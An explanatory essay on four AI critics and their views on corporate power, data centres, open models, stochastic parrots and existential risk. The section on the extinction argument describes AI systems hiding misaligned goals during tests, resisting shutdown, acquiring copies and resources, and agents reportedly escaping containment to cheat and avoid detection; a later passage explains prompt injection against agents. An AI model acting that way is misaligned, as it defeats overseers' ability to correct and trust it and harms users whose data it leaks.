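# Naomi Klein, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker on AI

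## The four critics and the extinction argument they reject

Naomi Klein, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker are among the best-known critics of the artificial intelligence industry. Klein writes about capitalism and climate, Bender is a linguist, Gebru is a computer scientist, and Whittaker is the president of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. All four want attention on the harm AI already does through exploited labour, biased decisions, surveillance, pollution and military use. They distrust the warning, which many AI researchers and company heads now give, that the technology could kill everyone or slip permanently out of human control.

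People who give that warning call the danger "existential risk". Whether the four critics have answered the warning or only changed the subject depends on its exact claims and on each critic's expertise.

### Four careers

Klein came to AI from the study of crises. In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) she argued that governments and companies exploit the disorientation after a war, a coup or a natural disaster to push through market policies that voters would otherwise refuse. In her University of British Columbia profile, *Naomi Klein*, she describes applying the same analysis to climate disasters such as Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico. Her climate books, *This Changes Everything* (2014) and *On Fire* (2019), explore how a large shock might instead strengthen democratic rights and protect nature. She turned to technology firms in May 2020 with "Screen New Deal", an essay that described the pandemic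 as their opportunity to take over more of schooling, medicine and government. *AI and the Future of Extractive Politics*, a project at the UBC Centre for Climate Justice, which she co-directs, covers the water and energy use of data centres as well as labour and militarism. According to her website, she and the writer Astra Taylor published *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World* in September 2026. Her expertise is in who gains and who loses from a build-out, and she relies on others, including Bender, for what the machines can do.

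Bender works in computational linguistics, the field that builds and studies programs for processing human language. According to 404 Media, she is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where she directs the master's programme in computational linguistics and is an affiliate of the computer science school. Long before chatbots became famous, she led the Grammar Matrix, a toolkit with which linguists write explicit, machine-readable grammars for very different languages. Such a grammar pairs each sentence with a formal representation of its meaning. Nobody builds such pairings into a large language model, so it is unsurprising that Bender has asked what, if anything, connects these models' word sequences to meaning. She was the lead author of the 2021 paper that gave critics the phrase "stochastic parrots", and Gebru was a co-author.

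Gebru earned her doctorate at Stanford and then, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Timnit Gebru*, studied algorithmic bias at Microsoft Research. With the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini she wrote *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs' highest error rates were 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. At Google she co-led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

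Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 made her famous outside the field. Google had asked her to withdraw a paper on large language models she and her co-authors had submitted to a conference. The IET, a British engineering body, identifies it as the stochastic parrots paper. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff the paper ignored too much relevant work, including work on how to reduce the problems it raised. Gebru called the review opaque and irregular, and wrote to an internal mailing list accusing the company of paying lip service to diversity. She had told a manager that she would resign after a transition period if the company would not address her concerns (Fortune, 2020). Google refused her conditions, accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited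 her email to the list as behaviour it did not expect of a manager.

Google has maintained ever since that Gebru resigned, while she says Google fired her. The sequence of events is mostly undisputed. She offered to leave at a later date, on a condition, and Google ended her employment immediately, so "forced exit" is a fair description under either account. Within days, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google staff, had signed a letter supporting her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and Fortune (2021) reported the company's statement that she had removed confidential documents from its network.

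A year to the day after her ouster, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) describes its aim as research free of the large technology companies and rooted in the communities that AI affects. Gebru believed AI's harms were preventable, and she did not found DAIR to oppose AI as such. She also held that treating AI as superhuman had misled people into thinking it was inevitable and beyond their control. She made this complaint a year before ChatGPT was released, and well before most politicians had heard of existential risk.

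Whittaker spent more than a decade at Google. According to the AI Now Institute's *Meredith Whittaker*, she led product and engineering teams there, founded its Open Research Group and co-founded M-Lab, a network that measures internet performance. While still at the company she also co-founded AI Now, a research institute on the social effects of AI, then based at New York University. In November 2018 some 20,000 Google workers walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment allegations against senior executives, and re:publica's *Meredith Whittaker* calls her a central organiser. That year she and other Google staff also campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with machine learning. She left in 2019. techyes' profile *Signal president Meredith Whittaker* counts her among several organisers who said they had suffered retaliation. She later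 advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI, and in 2022 became president of Signal, a messaging app run by a non-profit foundation. Signal encrypts messages so that only sender and recipient can read them, and it keeps almost no data about its users. It thus offers an alternative to the business of collecting data, from which, in her view, the present AI industry grew.

The four critics come from different trades and belong to no common institution, and Klein formed her views without having worked in the field. Still, they know one another's work and help to circulate it. When Google pushed Gebru out, Whittaker publicly called it retaliation. In April 2022 Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and the sociologist Alex Hanna, now DAIR's director of research, were discussing in a group chat how to answer inflated claims about AI. *The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) recounts how that chat led to Bender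 and Hanna's podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Klein was the guest on a February 2026 episode, *How the War Department Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), which went through a Pentagon press release line by line. That same month the AI Now Institute published an interview with Klein in a series that also included one with Whittaker. Agreement among people this closely linked is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be. The same caution applies to the researchers who warn of extinction, who are also a small and well-connected group.

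### How a large language model works

Much of the quarrel is about large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To build one, engineers begin with an enormous collection of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every token that could come next.

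At first the parameters are random, and so are the predictions. In training, the program is given a passage, its prediction is compared with the token that actually follows, and a penalty is computed. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. A standard procedure then calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the penalty, and makes those changes. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a program that predicts text very well. To do this, it has to learn much more than grammar, since the best guess after "the capital of Peru is" depends on geography.

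The program produces text by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the input and running again. After the first stage of training, a model only continues documents, so developers train it further. People write sample answers and rank competing ones, and the developers adjust the parameters to favour the kind of answer that people ranked highly. They also set the model problems with checkable results, in mathematics or programming, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. They may then connect the model to other software, so that its output can run code, search the web or send messages. A model that works through a task over many steps using such software is called an agent.

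No one writes down at any stage what the finished program should believe or aim at. Any beliefs or aims it has are in billions of numbers that researchers can only partly read. Bender sees this process as making a machine that produces plausible word sequences, while those who fear extinction think engineers are building ever more capable agents whose aims they cannot inspect.

### The case for existential risk

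The best-known expression of that fear came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not include the argument for extinction risk, which has four premises.

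Companies are trying to build systems that exceed people at most intellectual work, and they may succeed. OpenAI's founding charter defines its goal as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Nothing in physics or biology suggests that the human brain is the upper limit of intelligence, since it had to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts. The premise requires only a real chance of success, not that success be near or certain.

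Nobody can reliably set the goals of such a system, or check them afterwards. A system has a goal, in the sense used here, if it selects actions that bring about some outcome across a wide range of circumstances, whether or not it consciously wishes for that outcome. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour while the trainers are watching. A system that behaves well in every test may have the goal its developers wanted, or another goal that good behaviour in tests happens to serve. More capable systems are better at telling tests from real use. Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the leading companies admit to catastrophic risks yet offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

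A capable system with the wrong goal may also resist correction. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) without assuming malice or a survival instinct. A system is less likely to achieve its goal if it is switched off or rewritten, so plans that avoid this are more likely to succeed. Money, computing power and spare copies of itself are useful for almost any goal, so the system also has reason to acquire them. Until recently this argument was theoretical. Bengio now points to incidents in 2026 in which, he told the Council, agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

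The danger is existential because the result could be irreversible. Engineering usually becomes safe through failure. After a bridge falls or an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and the next design is better. This works only if people survive the failure and are still in charge. If a system can outplan the people overseeing it and has copied itself beyond their reach, they may not get a chance to improve the design.

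A person can be unsure of every premise and still find the conclusion alarming. If someone gives each of the four premises an even chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, but no regulator would license an aircraft or a reactor at those odds. The conclusion also doesn't depend on any special concern for distant generations, since everyone now alive is at risk. But anyone with strong grounds for rejecting a single premise can bring the total close to zero, however plausible the others are.

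Neither laureate has softened his position. Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that plans to keep AI submissive would fail because the systems would be much smarter than the people controlling them, and he suggested giving them something like a mother's concern for her child. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, described recent cybersecurity incidents as a preview of losing control. A week later, he called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Their standing in the field gives their warnings some weight but cannot settle the matter, since Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has long dismissed such fears.

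The four critics attack different parts of this argument. Bender and Hanna open *The AI Con* with a US Senate forum in late 2023 where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, and Bender and Hanna dismiss the exercise as fantasy with no data behind it. A spread that wide suggests that nobody has a sound method of estimating the probability, but it isn't evidence that the probability is low.

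Gebru disputes the capabilities AI companies claim and questions their motives. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that executives market faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent, and that this leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules it must obey. The charge about motives fits company heads far better than Bengio, a university professor who wants their work put under something like arms control. In an October 2026 BBC interview by Mohan (2026), *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*, Whittaker disputed forecasts of an AI apocalypse and said the danger comes from careless use. This may be less of a disagreement than it sounds, because a company that connects a poorly understood agent to critical systems is using it carelessly.

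Klein's objection is the least direct. She mocks the hope of summoning "a digital god", but she does not think catastrophe is far-fetched. On the podcast with Bender and Hanna, she raised a danger that would not require superintelligence. She worried about nuclear-armed states building error-prone AI into their military systems just as the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired.

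## Klein and Whittaker on corporate power

Klein and Whittaker write about the companies that build language models, how those companies pay for the work, and how much control over other people the work gives them. They say little about how the models work internally.

### Klein's essay on "hallucination"

On 8 May 2023 the Guardian published Klein's essay "AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are", which the blog post *Links #3* (2023) recommended. In AI, a hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Klein asked why the industry preferred that word to "glitches" or "algorithmic junk". According to *AI's Greatest Lie* (Romero, 2023), her answer was that the word lets companies admit a fault while implying that a mind committed it. She wrote that the companies' executives were the ones hallucinating when they promised that AI would end poverty or fix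 the climate.

Klein's climate example was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whose reasoning made climate change sound like a problem that needed more intelligence to solve. She replied that highly qualified people have been telling governments for decades to cut emissions and leave carbon in the ground. According to ArnoldIT's *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* (2023), AI could help with poverty, disease and climate change in a society built around its citizens' well-being. Klein thinks the present economy is built to extract wealth from people and nature, and she expected AI to help it extract more.

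The point about climate is good, because politics has held back emissions cuts far more than ignorance has. The argument is weaker where nobody knows the answer, as with a disease that has no treatment. It also addresses only AI's promised benefits. An executive may be deluded about utopia and still be building something powerful and hard to control.

A widely shared AI-generated graphic pairs Klein with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and carries a fabricated quotation in which she accuses him of "strip-mining" human creativity. The US news programme Democracy Now! read the quotation on air as hers in July 2026 and then brought her on to correct it, as its *Digital Doppelgangers* records. Klein said she first thought the quotation was her own because she had said similar things. When she searched for a phrase she had actually used, Google's Gemini led her back to AI-generated pages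 containing the false quotation.

### The three-legged stool

In her February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, Klein said that countries and companies are racing to build the most powerful models, and that the only principle governing the race is more computing power. She argued that every competitor therefore takes in the same data and builds much the same data centres, which she called an unimaginable waste. She is right about training, where several firms pay separately to produce models that do similar jobs. But much of the computing goes into answering users' requests, and a data centre that serves one company's customers isn't repeating work done for another's.

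Klein argued that data centres' demand for electricity has given fossil fuel companies a lifeline. Solar power had just become cheaper than gas, and India, Pakistan and China were getting serious about renewables. Donald Trump could repeal climate rules, but he could not create the new customers for gas that AI has provided. Her example is Canada, which built facilities to export liquefied natural gas and then found Asian buyers less interested than it had hoped. Canadians are now discussing data centres that would use the gas. She also pointed to Elon Musk, once the best-known green entrepreneur, who runs his chatbot Grok on methane.

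The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) reports that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total. The agency expected them to use about 945 by 2030, with renewables covering nearly half of the increase and coal and gas a little over 40 per cent. The coal and gas share is some 200 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the roughly 18,000 that the world already generates from fossil fuels. So AI does give gas a new market, but a small one worldwide. The effect is much larger in places where data centres cluster, such as Memphis, where Musk is building a supercomputer.

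Buying clean power does not fully answer Klein's criticism either. On their podcast, Bender and Hanna discussed a Seattle Times report that Amazon had outbid a Washington utility for a huge solar farm in Oregon. The utility's customers still need electricity, and some of it may come from gas instead.

Klein calls the arrangement a "three-legged stool" of technology companies, fossil fuel companies and the state. In her account, the state, including its police and armed forces, buys what the public won't. She said governments are "marks" who pay for faulty technology because they fear being left behind.

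On the podcast with Bender and Hanna, Klein went further and called military contracts a bailout. In December 2025 the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, which offers Google's Gemini to its staff, and it soon announced that it would add Grok. Klein argued that AI companies lack a workable business model, find consumers unreliable, and envy the steady government income of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. Emil Michael, the official promoting the platform, used to be second in command at Uber, and Klein saw his career as a sign of the same move from consumers to the state. Bender agreed about the bailout but pointed out that Google was rich and had chosen to bet on data centres.

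### Is there a market?

Klein told the AI Now Institute that "there is no market for what they have just built". Taken literally, this is false. More than a billion people use AI. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue, meaning current sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, put its own at $14 billion in February, the month of Klein's interview. In June, an economist warned in Fortune that companies were spending more on AI even as the price per token fell.

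Klein's narrower claim is easier to defend. She said people love free ChatGPT and some will pay a little for it, but they won't pay what it costs to provide. Amazon alone planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic came to about a sixth of that. But data centres earn revenue over years, and the gap between spending and sales in early 2026 could close if sales kept growing as fast as they had been.

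Military money could not have closed the gap. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together these were worth less than half a per cent of Amazon's planned investment. Later contracts may be bigger, and this total excludes any secret ones. But on the public figures, the companies had not received a "bailout", though they may have hoped for one.

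Klein also worries about who answers for AI's mistakes. A chatbot's error in a shopping list does little harm, but the same sort of error in a war can kill people. The Pentagon said that linking Gemini to Google search would greatly reduce hallucinations. Klein called this nonsense, because a company able to do that would do it for every customer. She also fears a "permission structure" in which officers act on a machine's recommendation and nobody is held responsible. Her example is Israel's use of AI to choose targets, which she thinks has supplied reasons to bomb whole buildings without making the bombing precise. That danger would remain even if every AI company made a profit, and it might well grow if the systems became more accurate and officers stopped checking them.

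Klein told the AI Now Institute that AI could help with medical research, renewable energy and the revival of dying languages if it ran on smaller datasets that people had selected carefully. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits this description fairly well, since it learned from a public archive that biologists had built over decades. Klein noted that governments were cutting the university research that produces such data while trying to attract data centres.

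### End times fascism

Klein and Taylor place the technology industry in a wider political alliance, which they call "end times fascism". They first described it in a 2025 Guardian essay and developed it in their September 2026 book, *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World*. On her web page for the book, Klein explains that they wanted to publish it before the US midterm elections so that activists could use it.

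Taylor described the alliance in The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026). Religious fundamentalists want to hasten Armageddon so that Jesus will return. Tech accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, delight in the idea that a digital being might take over. Ethnonationalists see immigration as a mortal threat and want to fortify the border. All of them believe that this world is doomed and that their own group will survive. In a May 2025 interview with Democracy Now!, Klein said this belief set them apart from the fascists of the 1930s, who promised their followers a peaceful life after the struggle, a promise she does not see now.

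Klein and Taylor use the word "fascism" broadly, for "capitalism with bared teeth". *The end times will continue (until morale improves)* (Pothast, 2026), a sympathetic review, notes that a New York Times interviewer spent most of his time asking whether the word would alienate people who still needed convincing. Klein and Taylor also think the alliance is fragile. *Défaire le fascisme de la fin des temps* (Guillaud, 2026) gives their example of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who detests the "psychopaths" of Silicon Valley. Klein and Taylor add that most of Trump's voters wanted better jobs and lower prices and were not waiting for the end of the world.

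Lee (2026), in *Can We Survive Naomi Klein's Depiction of 'End Times Fascism'?*, was less convinced. She thought the section on AI and data centres supported the book's thesis best, and the one on anti-immigrant movements was only weakly connected to it. Her larger complaint was that Klein and Taylor do not tie these groups closely enough to Trump and his government, which leaves readers unsure whom to resist.

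Lee's criticism points to a difference between Klein's two explanations. The three-legged stool requires only ordinary interests, since a company that wants electricity quickly will buy gas turbines whether or not it expects an apocalypse. The book adds a shared apocalyptic outlook, which is much harder to test and which many people in the industry plainly don't have. The book also fits badly with her claim about demand. On her page for it, she warns of "job-consuming AI", yet in February she said that businesses were not seeing the efficiencies they had been promised. Both could be true if employers replaced people with AI that did the work worse, as she fears is happening in Britain's health service, but those employers would still be paying customers, which counts against her claim about demand.

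The alliance also has no clear place for people who fear AI and want to stop it. The Intercept opened its episode with a clip of Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could kill everyone within a decade. He and Bengio may agree with accelerationists about how powerful AI will become, but they see that as a reason to slow down. Gebru traces both camps to shared ideas in her TESCREAL thesis, but that claim needs a separate argument.

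### Whittaker on data and computing power

Whittaker's account begins with the commercial internet, where technology companies gave away services, collected personal data and sold advertising. This gave them vast stores of data, the infrastructure to process it and direct access to billions of people. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from these resources, not scientific breakthroughs. She repeated the point after ChatGPT appeared. Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024) reports her saying that companies with a decade of users' personal information had engineered the excitement. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she described AI as statistical systems trained on data that companies had gathered through surveillance.

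The history largely supports her on computing power. Researchers had worked out the basic method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but it produced spectacular results only once they had fast chips and enormous datasets. Techniques also advanced, above all with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer counts against her claim about breakthroughs, but it supports her claim that big companies dominate the research, because Google researchers introduced it in 2017.

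"Surveillance" is a less exact description of the training data. Language models learn mostly from web pages, books and computer code, and much less from private messages or records of what people click. OpenAI and Anthropic also started without an advertising business, but they needed computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had spent years building data centres. Surveillance is a better explanation of how some of these companies became so rich and well equipped than of what the models learned from.

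Whittaker's 2021 paper is also about who gets to study AI. If academics need a company's machines and money, the company can influence which questions they ask. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped university research and helped to punish dissenters. Academics' shortage of machines and money has since become worse. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) writes that training a new leading model costs billions of dollars, and that the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs can barely access the results. Research on extinction risk is also dependent on AI companies, which employ many of the researchers and control the models they study.

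### "Open" models

Many governments and smaller companies hope that open models will free them from this dependence. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that people had borrowed the word "open" from software, where its meaning is more precise, and expected too much of it.

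Whittaker made the case more bluntly in her February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute. She granted that open models are useful. A factory can run one on its own machines and keep its data private, and researchers can examine the model. If the developer releases the training data, they can study and extend that too. But somebody still has to supply the data, labour and data centres, and the largest companies keep their customers, economies of scale and power to set standards. She sees two centres of power, the United States and China, and understands why everyone else is anxious, but she thinks openness reassures them without making them independent.

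The spread of Chinese models is a good test of this. In November 2026 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, covered a report on the subject by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. A business that can download a good model has an alternative to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and can bargain over price.

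Whittaker's argument still holds at other points in the chain. The models come from the second of her two centres of power, and the companies that made them can decide not to release their next models. Most businesses that use them will still rent the hardware. The committee chairs also saw a new dependence forming, since they called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. Open weights have weakened the leading American companies' control over models, but have done much less to change who owns the data centres.

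Signal uses a small open model that runs entirely on the phone and finds faces in photographs so that users can blur them. Whittaker said that large language models are too big to run on a phone. Apple and Google now put small language models on phones, but these are far weaker than the ones in data centres.

### Agents and private messages

Since 2025 Whittaker has warned most often about AI agents. Signal's encryption protects a message only while it travels between two phones. The people at each end have to be able to read it, so an agent with access to either phone can read it too, without breaking the encryption.

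She illustrated this with a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, that its Copilot assistant would be able to do a user's Christmas shopping by following the family group chat. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she listed what the assistant would need, including her credit card, browser, calendar, home address and Signal messages. She said this would amount to "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal. Whittaker also gave a talk with her colleague Udbhav Tiwari in December 2025. *AI Agent, AI Spy*, LeVasseur's (2026) account of the talk, stresses that the problem gets worse as companies build such features into the operating system or hardware. Surveillance at that level covers everyone who uses the device and everything they do on it.

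Attackers can exploit this access as well. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It might then forward emails or give a thief access to an account. Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, reports Whittaker's view that companies release such products anyway because they have spent so much on infrastructure that they must justify their valuations to investors every quarter, and so they bypass their own security teams. Meta says its assistant can't read WhatsApp messages unless a user sends them to it. That addresses the risk from an assistant people choose to consult, but not from an agent built into the phone.

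This is the best-supported part of Whittaker's case, since it follows from how encryption and agents work. But it does not show that useful AI has to spy on people. Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who founded Signal, now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read, according to Constantin (2026) in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*. He objects partly to AI safety itself, because a company that watches for dangerous uses has to watch its users.

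### Two explanations of the same companies

Klein and Whittaker agree that overspending drives companies to push AI where it doesn't belong, into armies in Klein's account and into operating systems in Whittaker's. Both also fear the military use of unreliable systems. Whittaker told Mohan that "we almost went to war with China," citing a CNN report that a chatbot used by US intelligence had invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and that the United States had prepared a military response.

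But Klein explains the industry through capitalism, the climate crisis and the rise of the far right, while Whittaker explains it through the infrastructure and habits of surveillance that internet companies built up over decades. If AI became hugely profitable and ran on solar power, much of Klein's economic argument would fail, but Whittaker would have more to worry about because the same few companies would be richer and harder to avoid. If a private chatbot like Confer became the norm, it would address much of Whittaker's complaint about surveillance but little of Klein's about data centres and war.

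Both explanations suggest why companies might keep building a system they could not control, since rivals, investors and governments are all pressing them to go faster. The explanations do not predict how capable AI will become.

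## Bender and Gebru on language models, hype and longtermism

How capable AI can become depends partly on how much a program can learn from text. Bender published an answer to that question two years before ChatGPT appeared, and much of what she and Gebru have since written about the industry builds on it.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), on natural language understanding, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from text alone. By "language model" they meant any system trained only to predict text. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, so understanding someone means working out the right intent from the expression. Intents are mostly about things outside language. Someone who says "it's cold in here" may want the listener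 to shut a window, though the words don't mention one. A language model's training data contains many expressions but not the intents behind them.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at statistics but knows no English and has never seen land. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B tends to answer A, so it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

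The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for an opinion. The octopus doesn't know what rope or coconuts are, but it can reply "Great job!", and A will probably make sense of that. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Elizabeth Weil retold the story in a 2023 New York magazine profile of Bender, when millions of people were already exchanging messages with chatbots built on language models.

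By definition, the octopus in the story doesn't know what the messages mean, because it has no access to anything they are about. Bender and Koller also predict that this ignorance will show in its answers, and that prediction has held up poorly. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly the same year. Today's chatbots also give reasonable advice about bears, because people have written a lot of it.

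Training has changed as well. In another version of the argument, Bender and Koller imagined a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub but has no compiler and no examples of what the programs do when they run. They argued that it could not learn to execute a program. Developers now train models on whether the code they generate works, which supplies much of what the imagined model lacked. A model trained this way no longer fits Bender and Koller's definition of a language model, so their argument does not cover it.

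### The stochastic parrots paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. The paper, which led to Gebru's exit from Google, is mostly about the drawbacks of size, and the argument about meaning takes up only a small part of it.

They began with energy and money, taking their figures from a study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. One training procedure for a translation model had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Raising an English-to-German translation model's score by 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of quality, cost about $150,000 in computing.

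The 284 tonnes was a poor example because it came from a search in which a computer tries out many designs for a model, which takes far more computation than training one. Later in 2021 David Patterson, Jeff Dean and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes. But they also put the training of GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, so ordinary training had already exceeded 284 tonnes. Bender and colleagues foresaw that answering users' requests might eventually take more energy than training. They also asked who bears the harm from these emissions. People in the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas, and in 2021 nobody was building a comparable model for Dhivehi, the language they speak.

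Bender and colleagues also argued that even a huge collection of web pages doesn't represent everybody, because people are left out at several stages. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. Developers then choose where to collect text. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where a survey had found that about two-thirds of American users were men. Finally, developers clean the text, and the makers of one large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. This removed a lot of pornography, but also pages on which gay and transgender people used some of the same words about themselves. Gebru was still making this criticism in 2026, when she described Wikipedia as "overwhelmingly Western and male" in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning*.

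They called the next problem "documentation debt". If developers collect more text than they can document, nobody can later find out what a model learned from or trace a fault to its source. They recommended that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much as they can document. The industry did the opposite, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the training data. Gebru told Scientific American in June 2026 that her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy", citing poor documentation and the testing of models on their own training data. Companies have done more to reduce offensive output, through further training, but that doesn't tell outsiders what the training data contained.

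Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). People who see fluent text still assume that someone meant something by it, and they can't easily stop. Bender and colleagues gave the example of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook in 2017. The site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. A garbled translation might have made the police doubt it, but this one was fluent.

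They denied that a language model's text rests on an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's mind. Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, went through the passage line by line. He agreed that a language model has no message of its own. He had most trouble with the denial about the reader, because companies use people's ratings to tune the text for an imagined reader. On the denial about the world, he granted that a language model can look up whether a train has left, but noted that the answer reaches it as more text. That point is weaker than it looks, because a signaller in a windowless control room, though they have seen a train, also learns where the trains are from symbols on a screen.

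### What the phrase covers

Over the next five years, people came to use "stochastic parrot" as a criticism of AI in general, and in 2026 two of the paper's authors tried to restore its narrower meaning. Bender told IEEE Spectrum in June that it had never been a label for all AI. According to Ainauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she said it referred to large language models that generate synthetic text, and that she hadn't meant it as an insult.

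Mitchell, Gebru's former co-lead at Google, titled a post "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". She still thinks the phrase fits language models, because they parrot short spans of text according to how probable they are, which is also why they rarely repeat a whole document word for word. But she does not think it fits an "AI system", such as a chatbot connected to a search engine and other software.

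Bender and Mitchell agree about language models but disagree about the word "AI". Mitchell is willing to talk about AI systems and say what they are not. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She regards it as a marketing term from the start, since John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would tie together varied research projects for a funder. It now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. In her view, these are too different for anyone to say that "AI" is a parrot, or that it is intelligent.

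Both also want to stop people from treating software as a person. Mitchell says the phrase is a warning against inferring intelligence from fluent language. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise writers to describe what people use a system to do and to avoid metaphors of thought. This is good advice. But although fluency is poor evidence that a program can reason, it isn't evidence that the program can't. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, are impatient with the dispute over whether the models work. They would rather ask what kind of work the models do and who it harms.

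### What researchers found inside a model

The main objection to the parrot comparison is that researchers have looked inside language models and found something that behaves like meaning. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Before the model answered, they found a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to Texas, a word not in the question. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the model used many of the same internal patterns in all three languages.

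The researchers worked partly with a simplified copy of the model, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Still, when the researchers changed what they took to be the model's representation of Texas, the answer changed as it should have. The 2021 paper can't be right that a model joins its sequences "haphazardly".

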